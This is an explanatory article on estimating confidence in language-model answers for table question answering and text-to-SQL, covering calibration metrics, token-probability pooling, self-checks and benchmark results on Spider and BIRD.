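# Uncertainty Estimation for Language Models in Table Question Answering and Text-to-SQL

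## Questions over tables, generated SQL and measures of confidence

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about prose and about structured data, which is data organized in rows and columns, such as a spreadsheet, a table in a Wikipedia article or a hospital's database. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. Someone who doesn't have time to check every answer can then check the ones with low scores.

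A language model can be used to answer questions about tables in two ways. In direct table question answering (direct table QA), the model receives the whole table as text along with the question and writes the answer itself. In text-to-SQL, the model writes a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, and the database runs the query and returns the answer. A text-to-SQL model may never receive most of the data, because it mainly needs the schema, which defines the tables, their columns and the links between tables.

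The size of the data often determines whether it is practical for a model to answer directly from a table or to generate SQL. The databases in BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, average about 350 megabytes each, far more than fits in a prompt. A table from an encyclopedia article fits easily, and answering directly from it avoids having to build a database.

Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, define the text-to-SQL task as finding the query Q with the highest probability Pr(Q | q, S), given a question q and a schema S. This ranks possible queries against each other, but the top query can still be wrong, so the model's probability needs testing like any other candidate confidence score.

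### The patients on ward B

A short SQL query has three parts. `SELECT` names what to return, `FROM` names the table, and `WHERE` keeps only the rows that meet a condition. Dave and colleagues give the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?" and this query:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
```

`COUNT(*)` counts rows, which is correct here because each row of the table is one order. Longer queries add `JOIN`, which combines tables, and `GROUP BY`, which computes a separate result for each group of rows.

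Now suppose that a hospital keeps a table called `visits`, with one row per visit.

| visit_id | patient_id | ward | admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P07 | A | 3 March |
| 2 | P12 | B | 3 March |
| 3 | P31 | B | 4 March |
| 4 | P12 | B | 19 March |

A manager asks, "How many patients were on ward B?" The model first has to decide which parts of the schema the words refer to, a step known as schema linking: "patients" goes with the column `patient_id`, and "ward B" with the value `B` in the column `ward`. Then it has to choose how to count. Two queries look reasonable:

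```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM visits WHERE ward = 'B';
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id) FROM visits WHERE ward = 'B';
```

`DISTINCT` drops repeated values, so the second query counts each patient once. Patient P12 came to ward B twice, so the first query returns 3 and the second returns 2. The correct answer is 2, because the manager asked about patients and each row records a visit. Without the visit of 19 March, both queries would return 2.

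The 3 does not look wrong, because it is a small whole number like the right answer and the query ran without an error. A misspelt column name would have made the database return an error message. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) call such cases "deceptive failures", meaning valid SQL that executes but misses what the user meant. In *KwaiSQL*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of mistake as in the ward B query to explain what a model must learn in order to choose between two runnable queries. One query in their example counts rows and the other counts distinct entities.

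A similar problem arises when a model answers directly from the table. It may read the four rows and answer "3" because it counted visits or because it miscounted, and there is no query to inspect.

### How tables and SQL differ from ordinary text

Many differently written queries are equivalent. The answer 2 also comes from this one:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (SELECT DISTINCT patient_id FROM visits WHERE ward = 'B');
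```

The two queries return the same count as long as no `patient_id` is missing, because `COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)` skips missing values while the rewritten query counts them together as one extra patient. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that column order, aliases and `DISTINCT` only sometimes change what a query means. A method that compares queries as text will treat some equivalent queries as different. A model that spreads its probability over several correct wordings of a query will appear less confident than it should.

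At the same time, whether a query is right depends on a few tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, each a word or less, that a language model generates. The two candidate queries for ward B share nearly all of their tokens, so averaging confidence over the whole query can hide low confidence in the few that differ.

A system can also check generated SQL by running it, which it can't do with ordinary text. Running a query immediately shows whether the SQL is broken, and it lets the system compare queries by their results. But if nobody in a visits table came back, the right query and the wrong one would return the same result, so the comparison would group them together.

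Finally, the visits table could be given to a model in several common text formats, such as Markdown, HTML, JSON or CSV, with no loss of content. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, treats a change of answer between formats as a warning, on the reasoning that a model that had worked from the table's content would give the same answer each time.

### Benchmarks, and accuracy in late 2026

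Two benchmarks cover direct table QA. WikiTableQuestions, from 2015, contains multi-step questions about roughly 2,100 Wikipedia tables. TableBench, from 2025, is much harder and covers numerical reasoning, fact checking and data analysis. In Voss's tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 76.2% of the WikiTableQuestions sample and 36.1% of the TableBench sample.

The text-to-SQL dataset Spider has 10,181 questions over 200 databases in 138 subject areas, and tests models on databases that did not appear in training. BIRD has 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 larger databases with messy, real-world values. Many of its questions come with a note of outside knowledge, for example that loans require the account type "OWNER". EHRSQL covers hospital records. Its questions are based on a survey of hospital staff, and some have no answer in the database.

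Each text-to-SQL benchmark supplies a reference query for every answerable question. The usual metric, execution accuracy, counts a generated query as correct when it returns the same result as the reference query. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this test can mislead when the database happens to contain no repeated or missing values.

By that measure, the best scores on BIRD's public leaderboard rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026, according to *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all of that rise had happened by 28 September 2025, when the system described in *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) led the leaderboard with 81.67% on the test set. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, according to the website for BIRD's paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*.

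A system's BIRD score can depend on which set of questions is used. The Agentar system scored 74.90% on the development set, almost seven points below its test score. Most research on confidence uses the development set because BIRD keeps the test questions private. In November 2026 Zhao and colleagues reached 74.67% on the development set with a system built on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. They drew 16 candidate queries for each question, and at least one candidate was correct for 82.83% of the questions. So for about 8% of questions, the model wrote a correct query but the system returned a wrong one.

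The strongest results come from a subset of 498 BIRD questions for which experts corrected the reference queries. On this subset, Zhu and colleagues report scores in the mid-80s for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, two leading commercial models. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, report 93.0% for Kimi-K2.6, an open model that they trained further on 2,500 expert-checked examples. Their system samples 16 queries and returns one from the largest group with matching results. Its score equals the human score, although the humans answered BIRD's test questions and not these 498. The corrections matter because about 37% of the annotations in BIRD's development set contain an error, according to an estimate by Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) in *SALUS*.

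Spider 2.0, a successor to Spider, draws on company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and its queries often run past 100 lines. When it appeared in late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 17% of the tasks. An agent built on the same model had scored 91.2% on the original Spider and 73.0% on BIRD, as Dave and colleagues recount. By October 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported a top leaderboard score above 90%. On the site of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, the leading entry for the version hosted on the Snowflake cloud service scored 90.31, and the next scored 86.28. Open models without elaborate tooling score much lower. A 235-billion-parameter model that Zhu and Choi trained scored 55.58% on the same version, with 128 samples per question.

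Even the leading systems get between one in ten and one in five questions wrong, according to the benchmarks' scoring. Most published tests of confidence scores use models from 2024 or 2025, which make more mistakes.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated when the stated confidence agrees with the observed share of correct answers, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, write the condition as

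```
P(Y = 1 | s(X) = p) = p
```

where X is the generated query, s(X) its score, and Y is 1 if the query is correct and 0 if not. Discrimination is the other virtue: correct answers should score higher than wrong ones, whatever the actual numbers.

A confidence score between 0 and 1 may not be reliable as a probability. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 72.9% of 1,515 BIRD questions correctly, and a hand-designed rule scored each answer. Accuracy was 84.4% for answers scored from 0.9 to 1.0, 62.5% for those from 0.8 to 0.9, and 36.5% for those from 0.7 to 0.8. These scores were poorly calibrated, but higher scores still went with higher accuracy. That pattern did not hold at lower scores, where the rule had capped 534 answers at exactly 0.59 and 70.4% of them were correct.

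Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the first virtue. No test set contains enough answers at every exact value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

```
ECE = sum over bins of (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|
```

Here n_k is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total, and a perfect score is zero. The result depends on how the bins are drawn, so Liu and colleagues also report a variant in which every bin holds the same number of answers. Other estimators use smoothing instead of bins. The choice of estimator can change the figure a great deal, so two ECE figures are comparable only if they come from the same one. For the confidence percentages that GPT-4o-mini generated on WikiTableQuestions, Voss obtained an ECE of 0.300 with ten bins and 0.638 with a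 smoothed version.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, with a correct answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It reflects both calibration and how well the confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it would be 1 if every correct answer scored 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01, even though those scores would be useless as probabilities.

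### Ten queries at 95%

Suppose that a model writes ten queries, seven of them correct, and states 95% confidence in each.

All ten scores fall in one bin, where the average confidence is 0.95 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is 0.25. For the Brier score, each correct query contributes (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 and each wrong one contributes 0.95² = 0.9025. The total is 7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025 = 2.725, and dividing by ten gives 0.2725. All 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong query are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

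The overconfidence is easy to repair with some labelled examples, meaning past answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Platt scaling fits a curve from raw scores to probabilities:

```
new score = sigmoid(w0 + w1 × logit(s))
```

The logit of s is the logarithm of its odds, log(s / (1 − s)). The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns log-odds back into a probability. Liu and colleagues fitted the two weights, w0 and w1, by logistic regression on the labelled examples, using 1,034 for Spider and 1,000 for BIRD.

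In the ten-query case, the raw log-odds are log(19), about 2.944, and the target is log(7/3), about 0.847. Setting w1 = 1 and w0 = −2.097 moves every score from 95% to 70%. Temperature scaling, the special case where w0 = 0, does the same with w1 = 0.288. Both curves fit the data equally well because all ten scores are identical.

At 70%, the average confidence equals the accuracy, so the ECE drops to 0. On new questions it could differ from 0, since the next ten queries might contain six correct ones, or nine. The Brier score becomes (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21, an improvement of 0.0625, which is the square of the old 0.25 gap. Anyone who knew the overall accuracy but nothing about the individual queries would get the same score, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. AUROC is still 0.5, because all 21 pairs of a correct and an incorrect query are still tied.

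Rescaling doesn't correct the ranking of queries with different scores either. Under the first pair of weights, a wrong query at 0.97 and a correct one at 0.90 move to about 0.80 and 0.53, so the wrong query still scores higher. Any strictly increasing map preserves the order of every pair, so it cannot raise AUROC. Only a negative w1 would change the order, by reversing it, and that helps only when the raw scores usually rank wrong queries above correct ones.

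Isotonic regression, the main alternative, replaces Platt's fixed curve shape with a step function that never decreases. It sorts the labelled answers by raw score. Where a higher-scoring group was right less often than the group below it, the procedure merges the two and assigns both their joint accuracy. The BIRD answers capped at 0.59 would require such merging because they were right far more often than the answers between 0.7 and 0.8. A step function can fit irregular shapes that Platt's two weights cannot, but it needs more labelled examples to do so reliably. Merging creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly, but it never ranks a lower raw score above a higher one.

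Real scores behave much like those of the ten queries. Voss applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression to scores from Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model. These methods cut ECE from 0.315 to below 0.05, but AUROC stayed at 0.518. Improving the ranking requires new information about each answer, so that two answers with the same raw score can receive different probabilities.

### Coverage and risk

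Ranking matters most when a system may abstain, meaning withhold an answer. The simplest policy returns an answer only if its score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Marginal risk is the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, which equals coverage times selective risk.

Suppose a second method scores the same ten queries. It gives 90% to six of the correct queries and one wrong one, and 40% to the remaining correct query and the other two wrong ones.

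| Scores for the ten queries | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 95% | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.50 |
| All at 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Seven at 90%, three at 40% | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.76 |

Assigning 70% confidence to every query gives the best ECE, but it doesn't help a user decide which query to distrust. With the second method and a threshold of 50%, the system answers seven of the ten questions and gets one wrong. Coverage is 70%, selective risk is one in seven, or about 14%, and marginal risk is 10%.

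A manager who receives a number from the system wants to know the selective risk, the chance that this number is wrong. Marginal risk is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. A system can reduce it to zero by never answering, so it means little without the coverage. When all ten scores are equal, whether at 95% or at 70%, a threshold can only accept every answer, which puts both risks at 30%, or reject them all.

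## Token probabilities and self-reported confidence for generated SQL

The least compute-intensive way to get information about an individual query is to use the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. At every step, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the question, the schema and the query so far. Using a follow-up prompt to ask the model whether the query is correct also takes little compute. Neither method requires sampling extra queries or running the query on the database.

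### Four ways to pool token probabilities

A query of n tokens comes with n probabilities, and a confidence score has to combine them. Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024), in *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, compared four formulas, where p_1 to p_n are the probabilities of the tokens in the finished query:

```
product        = p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_n
geometric mean = (p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_n)^(1/n)
minimum        = the smallest of p_1, ..., p_n
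average        = (p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_n) / n
```

The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model would generate exactly this query if it sampled each token from its predicted probabilities. The geometric mean corrects this product for query length. Many papers instead report the logarithm of the geometric mean, called the mean or length-normalized log-probability, which ranks queries in the same order.

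A 10-token query in which nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.5 has a total probability of about 0.46, nearly the same as the 0.45 for a 40-token query in which every token has 0.98.

| Query | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, one of them at 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 40 tokens, all at 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The short query could count visits to ward B. After `COUNT(`, the model splits its probability about evenly between `*` and `DISTINCT`. The query has roughly an even chance of being wrong, which matches the product and the minimum. The average is 0.94 because the other nine tokens are easy to predict, even though the answer depends on this one.

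In the long query, the model is confident in every token. The product is low only because it multiplies forty probabilities of 0.98, and at 100 tokens it would be 0.13. If every alternative token would have made the query wrong, 0.45 is about right. In SQL, though, some of the remaining 2% at each step goes to a lower-case keyword, a different alias or a reordered condition, none of which changes the result, so 0.45 may be too pessimistic.

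The minimum avoids both problems in this example, but it depends on a single token, which may be harmless, such as an unusual alias.

### Early measurements on small parsers

Before chatbots became the usual way to generate SQL, *Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022) measured the calibration of smaller models trained for the task, with 60 to 770 million parameters. The models' token probabilities matched their accuracy fairly well when they translated requests to a digital assistant into programs, but they were substantially overconfident on Spider and on CoSQL, a conversational dataset over the same databases.

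A shortage of training data explained little of the higher expected calibration error (ECE) on Spider. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme cut one assistant dataset to 7,794 examples, the size of Spider's training set, their smallest model's token-level ECE rose only from 0.013 to 0.024, compared with 0.076 on Spider. Confidence on Spider also tended to rise as questions became less like the training questions, even though accuracy fell. For one of the larger models, ECE on the hardest group of queries was about twice that on the easiest. Part of the overconfidence came from counting a query as correct only if it matched the reference text. Judging queries by their execution results reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

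Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme compared the minimum token probability with the average as a single score for a whole program, using the assistant requests rather than SQL. Two models had ECEs of 0.062 and 0.083 with the minimum, compared with 0.169 and 0.180 with the average. A third model did equally well with both. They explain the difference in the same way as the 10-token example, and add that grammar makes most tokens of a program easy to predict. They adopted the minimum, which became the baseline that later work tried to improve on.

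### Rescaled probabilities and self-checks

Ramachandran and Sarawagi compared the four formulas with methods that prompt a model to assess the SQL. They used 1,034 Spider questions and 1,534 BIRD questions, with queries from two generators. CodeS, an open model specialized in SQL, was correct on 59.1% of Spider and 19.6% of BIRD. The second generator was correct on 77.6% and 43.1%. The paper calls it GPT-4 but also identifies it as `gpt-3.5-turbo-16k`, an older and weaker OpenAI model, so it is unclear which one they used.

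The token probabilities came from four open models, which were given each finished query and computed the probability of each of its tokens. The method can therefore be used even when the generator's own probabilities are hidden. However, these models may assign low probabilities to tokens that reflect harmless differences in the generator's style.

For the self-check, a model received the question, the schema, the query and two options, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. The score was the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". For verbalized confidence, the model wrote a probability between 0 and 1. The table gives AUROC on Spider, then on BIRD.

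| Scoring model | Product | Minimum | Average | Geometric mean | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.785 / 0.746 | 0.689 / 0.667 | 0.620 / 0.717 | 0.620 / 0.697 | 0.489 / 0.588 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.797 / 0.747 | 0.655 / 0.655 | 0.603 / 0.708 | 0.580 / 0.692 | 0.804 / 0.796 |
| CodeS 7B | 0.746 / 0.730 | 0.636 / 0.651 | 0.541 / 0.618 | 0.539 / 0.631 | – |
| Codestral 22B | 0.788 / 0.757 | 0.663 / 0.670 | 0.606 / 0.705 | 0.598 / 0.694 | – |
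| CodeLlama 7B | – | – | – | – | 0.600 / 0.621 |
| "GPT-4" | – | – | – | – | 0.701 / 0.707 |

The product was the best of the four formulas for every model on both benchmarks. The paper's subtitle is "No Need to Ask—Just Rescale Model Probabilities". That conclusion holds for the 8B Llama model, whose self-check ranked Spider queries slightly worse than guessing, but not for the 70B model, whose self-check ranked queries about as well as the product on Spider and clearly better on BIRD. After rescaling, the 70B model's self-check also had a better Brier score than the product on both benchmarks.

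Verbalized confidence from GPT-4 had an AUROC of only 0.598 on Spider and 0.584 on BIRD, well below the same model's self-check. Ramachandran and Sarawagi also tried a relative score. They had GPT-4 write ten structurally different queries for each question and discarded those equivalent to the original. They then used CodeS to compute each query's product of token probabilities and subtracted the highest product among the remaining alternatives from the original's. This score had an AUROC of 0.747 on Spider and 0.701 on BIRD, no real improvement on the CodeS product alone.

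The raw products were very poorly calibrated. With Llama 70B, their ECE on Spider was 0.684, almost exactly the average accuracy of the two generators, so nearly all of them must have been close to zero. The raw minimum had an ECE of 0.682, which suggests that almost every query contained at least one token to which Llama assigned a very low probability. About two-thirds of the queries were correct, so such a token usually did not make the query wrong, which may be why the minimum ranked queries so poorly. The raw average had an ECE of 0.049 on Spider but 0.445 on BIRD. After rescaling, every method had an ECE between about 0.10 and 0.15 on Spider and between 0.06 and 0.10 on BIRD, so the methods then differed mainly in how well they ranked queries.

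### Calibrating on the same database

In those tests, the labelled examples used for rescaling came from different databases than the test questions. A company with one database could instead label some of its own past queries. Ramachandran and Sarawagi compared the two approaches for a system that runs a query without human review if its rescaled score is at least 0.9. In the table, precision is the share of accepted queries that are correct, and recall is the share of correct queries that the system accepts.

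| Llama 70B score | Labelled examples from | Spider precision / recall | BIRD precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | same database | 86.1% / 57.3% | 65.1% / 8.7% |
| Product | other databases | 90.4% / 41.0% | 72.8% / 2.8% |
| Self-check | same database | 85.3% / 54.2% | 64.5% / 21.7% |
| Self-check | other databases | 88.2% / 32.7% | 86.3% / 1.8% |

Examples from the same database let the system accept more correct queries but somewhat reduce precision. With the product, recall rose in 15 of Spider's 20 databases and 10 of BIRD's 11.

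A shared curve fitted on other data can be too strict for one database and too lenient for another. On a small database about hiring employees, the shared curve accepted 38.2% of the correct queries and no incorrect ones, while a curve fitted on that database accepted 85.3% of the correct queries at 93.9% precision. On a database of world geography, the shared curve accepted half of the correct queries, but only 73.1% of the queries it accepted were correct. A curve fitted on that database accepted only 10.3% of the correct queries but improved the Brier score from 0.292 to 0.212.

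Using examples from the same database doesn't always help. On a real estate database, the Brier score worsened from 0.204 to 0.331, perhaps because Spider has only about 50 questions per database, too few to fit a reliable curve. On BIRD, neither approach made a score of 0.9 correspond to 90% accuracy. With examples from the same database, about 65% of the queries accepted at that threshold were correct, and the system rejected most of the correct queries.

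### Scores that use the grammar of SQL

If harmless tokens distort the pooled score, they can be removed before pooling. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) compares three ways of selecting tokens. Full-token confidence pools all of them. Schema-linked confidence keeps only table names, column names and the values in conditions. SQL-aware confidence keeps every token that affects the meaning and adds up the probabilities of equivalent spellings.

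The SQL-aware score takes several steps:

- It drops extra spaces, redundant parentheses and optional words, such as `AS` before an alias or `INNER` in `INNER JOIN`.
- It merges upper and lower case. If `SELECT` has a probability of 0.60 and `select` has 0.38, the merged token has 0.98.
- It merges orders that make no difference, so that `SELECT a, b` also receives the probability of `SELECT b, a`.
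- It merges synonyms such as `!=` and `<>`, and equivalent conditions such as `x = y` and `y = x`.

One of the paper's examples is a correct query that counts comments with a score above 60. The model gave the opening `SELECT` a probability of 0.200 and `FROM` a probability of 0.701. The average over all tokens was 0.79, and the SQL-aware average was above 0.99.

These steps cover only variants that differ locally, so they miss cases where a query with a subquery, like the rewritten ward B query, can return the same answer as one without. For the query that counts visits, the schema-linked score includes `visits`, `ward` and `B` but leaves out the choice between `*` and `DISTINCT` that makes the query wrong.

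Maleki and colleagues tested these scores on GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek 6.7B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder, using the models' own token probabilities. They added three measures of agreement among sampled queries: the share that return the same rows, the share whose embeddings fall in the same cluster, and the share that use the same tables, columns and values. They also ran a true-or-false self-check and asked each model for a confidence from 0 to 100, directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or after reasoning with the query's results in the prompt. The table gives AUROC on Spider and then on BIRD, with the range of ECE on BIRD across the four models.

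| Score | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 | ECE on BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-token, average | 0.631 / 0.749 | 0.584 / 0.740 | 0.684 / 0.752 | 0.618 / 0.766 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Full-token, product | 0.681 / 0.724 | 0.630 / 0.678 | 0.772 / 0.724 | 0.705 / 0.723 | 0.24–0.28 |
| Schema-linked, average | 0.630 / 0.771 | 0.531 / 0.767 | 0.657 / 0.785 | 0.638 / 0.781 | 0.18–0.20 |
| Schema-linked, product | 0.654 / 0.737 | 0.612 / 0.699 | 0.699 / 0.777 | 0.670 / 0.740 | 0.20–0.24 |
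| SQL-aware, average | 0.650 / 0.791 | 0.581 / 0.779 | 0.689 / 0.831 | 0.651 / 0.799 | 0.10–0.12 |
| SQL-aware, product | 0.717 / 0.730 | 0.653 / 0.712 | 0.799 / 0.814 | 0.749 / 0.753 | 0.18–0.23 |
| Agreement in results | 0.659 / 0.674 | 0.633 / 0.665 | 0.718 / 0.763 | 0.683 / 0.712 | 0.21–0.28 |
| Agreement in embeddings | 0.584 / 0.612 | 0.606 / 0.610 | 0.653 / 0.738 | 0.637 / 0.672 | 0.25–0.34 |
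| Agreement in schema links | 0.600 / 0.645 | 0.617 / 0.632 | 0.673 / 0.741 | 0.658 / 0.701 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Verbalized, direct | 0.555 / 0.557 | 0.560 / 0.562 | 0.561 / 0.584 | 0.549 / 0.561 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Verbalized, after reasoning | 0.581 / 0.571 | 0.606 / 0.588 | 0.572 / 0.595 | 0.554 / 0.570 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Verbalized, with results | 0.587 / 0.577 | 0.609 / 0.592 | 0.611 / 0.632 | 0.593 / 0.608 | 0.30–0.52 |
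| Self-check | 0.558 / 0.558 | 0.582 / 0.567 | 0.573 / 0.595 | 0.568 / 0.565 | 0.43–0.48 |

The SQL-aware score ranked first for every model when computed as a product on Spider and as an average on BIRD. Agreement in results was the best method that doesn't need token probabilities. Verbalized confidence and self-checks ranked the generated SQL little better than random guessing. On BIRD, the expected calibration error (ECE) of direct verbalized confidence exceeded 0.5 for all four models.

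Maleki and colleagues then removed the SQL-aware steps one at a time, using the average on BIRD. Keeping the uninformative tokens lowered AUROC by 5.7%, and treating upper and lower case as different lowered it by 3.8%. Not merging different orders lowered it by 1.2%, and not merging synonyms or equivalent expressions lowered it by less than 1% each. When the uninformative tokens were kept but all the other steps were applied, AUROC was slightly below the 0.749 of GPT-3.5's full-token average, which uses none of the steps. The merging steps therefore seem to help only after the uninformative tokens are removed.

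### How much of the gain comes from running the query

The results above include what Maleki and colleagues call execution grounding, which accounts for whether a query runs. In their tests, removing it barely changes AUROC on Spider but changes it greatly on BIRD.

| AUROC on BIRD | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| SQL-aware average, with grounding | 0.791 | 0.779 |
| SQL-aware average, without | 0.681 | 0.638 |
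| Agreement in results, with grounding | 0.674 | 0.665 |
| Agreement in results, without | 0.670 | 0.660 |

Without grounding, the SQL-aware average is only slightly ahead of agreement for GPT-3.5 and is behind it for DeepSeek. Most of its lead on BIRD came from detecting queries that fail to run, which a database does immediately, without token probabilities. This weakens Dave and colleagues' recommendation to prefer SQL-aware scoring where running queries is too slow, because the score would then lose the grounding that gave it most of its advantage. That advantage should also shrink as models improve and write fewer queries that fail to run.

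Some of the correctness labels in the paper's examples look doubtful. One question asks how many under-age patients had an examination between 1990 and 1993. The generated query requires the current year minus 1993 to be less than 3, so it has returned zero in every year since 1996. The paper marks the query correct and treats its SQL-aware score of 0.98 as appropriate, but the query can be correct only if the reference query also returns zero.

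Another example repeats the ward B mistake. The question asks how many male patients have abnormal readings of a certain enzyme. The generated query joins to a table of laboratory tests and counts rows with `COUNT(*)`, while the reference query counts distinct patients. The two counts can match only if each counted patient has exactly one matching row, but the paper marks the generated query correct, and that query's SQL-aware score is 0.99. A handful of examples can't show how common such questionable labels are in the full test.

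Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* that scores based on agreement in results look better when the correctness labels come from the same database that was used to group the queries. Scores based on token probabilities don't get this advantage. The comparison by Maleki and colleagues may therefore slightly overstate how well agreement-based scores perform, but token probabilities still did better.

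### Product or average

In both studies, the product of token probabilities did better than the average on Spider. On BIRD, Ramachandran and Sarawagi found that the product did better for all four of their scoring models, while Maleki and colleagues found that the plain average over all tokens did better for all four of theirs.

Query length explains much of the pattern. Maleki and colleagues found that about 19% of the generated queries on Spider and 83% of those on BIRD had more than about 25 tokens. As queries get longer, small losses in token probability that are unrelated to correctness lower the product further. Ramachandran and Sarawagi's results show a similar trend. With Llama 70B, the product's lead over the average shrank from 0.194 on Spider to 0.039 on BIRD. The lead also shrank for the other three models, but the product stayed ahead in every case.

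Neither execution grounding nor rescaling explains the remaining disagreement. Without execution grounding, the full-token average still beat the product on BIRD, by 0.630 to 0.573 for GPT-3.5. Ramachandran and Sarawagi computed AUROC from the raw scores, not rescaled ones.

One possible reason is that their results appear to combine queries from both generators. The stronger generator was right more than twice as often on BIRD, so any score that happens to distinguish the two styles of SQL gets a higher AUROC, even if it is no better at separating correct from incorrect queries by the same generator. Another is that long queries tend to answer harder questions, so the product, which falls with length, also partly ranks queries by difficulty. How much that helps depends on the mix of questions and on how quickly a model's accuracy falls with difficulty. Neither paper separates these effects.

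A developer can compute all four pooled scores from the same stored probabilities, so a few hundred labelled queries from the target database are enough to compare them roughly. The developer can also use those labels to rescale the chosen score, since all four need rescaling.

### Why asking often fails on SQL

Research on short factual answers had found self-checks and verbalized confidence fairly useful. Ramachandran and Sarawagi suggest that the results differ for SQL because queries are longer. A model needs to know only one fact to judge an answer like "Paris", but to judge a query it has to work out what the SQL would compute, without seeing most of the rows, and compare that with the question. A small model may write plausible SQL by following familiar patterns and still be unable to evaluate it, which would explain the gap between the 8B and 70B Llama models.

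Models can also repeat errors of interpretation when they check their own queries. A model that took "patients" to mean visits when it wrote the ward B query may well do so again when it checks the query. Voss likewise found self-evaluation insufficient when models answer directly from a table.

Another problem with verbalized confidence is that it is nearly always high. In the tests by Maleki and colleagues, direct verbalized confidence had almost the same AUROC on Spider and BIRD, but its ECE was about 0.26 on Spider and between 0.52 and 0.59 on BIRD. We would expect this if the models gave similar scores on both benchmarks but were right less often on BIRD. A more accurate model that gave similarly high scores would therefore have a lower ECE, even if its scores were no better at distinguishing correct queries from incorrect ones.

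### Better results with newer models

A larger or newer model can be a much better judge of generated SQL. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared several models as judges of the same queries.

GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, and the study scored the most frequent one, which was correct 45.1% of the time. The mean log-probability separated correct from incorrect queries with an AUROC of 0.669. A self-check by GPT-4o-mini reached 0.724, and the same check by the larger GPT-4o reached 0.770. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model from Anthropic, stated a probability from 0 to 100 and reached 0.776.

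GPT-4o-mini's 0.724 is far above the 0.595 that Maleki and colleagues measured for the same model's self-check on BIRD, but the two studies used different questions and prompts. Richardson told the model to act as a strict reviewer, listed what to check (tables, columns, conditions, aggregation and result) and read the probability of "YES" from the first token of the reply. A true-or-false verdict alone would rank queries less well because it leaves them tied in two large groups. A poor result for one self-check prompt is therefore weak evidence against self-checks in general.

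The checks seem to rely on the query's logic. With only the question and the SQL, the AUROC was 0.692. Adding the schema barely changed it (0.688), while adding BIRD's notes of outside knowledge raised it to 0.724. GPT-4o's check had an AUROC of 0.813 on questions that need arithmetic, such as ratios and percentages, but only 0.609 on queries with `GROUP BY`.

The judge should probably be at least as capable as the model that wrote the query. When the stronger GPT-4.1-mini wrote the queries and GPT-4o-mini checked them, AUROC fell from 0.724 to 0.677. Judges from different companies also make different mistakes. The scores from GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of only 0.43. A fitted combination of the two reached an AUROC of 0.822 and an ECE of 0.031, compared with an ECE of 0.319 for GPT-4o's raw scores and 0.210 for Claude's.

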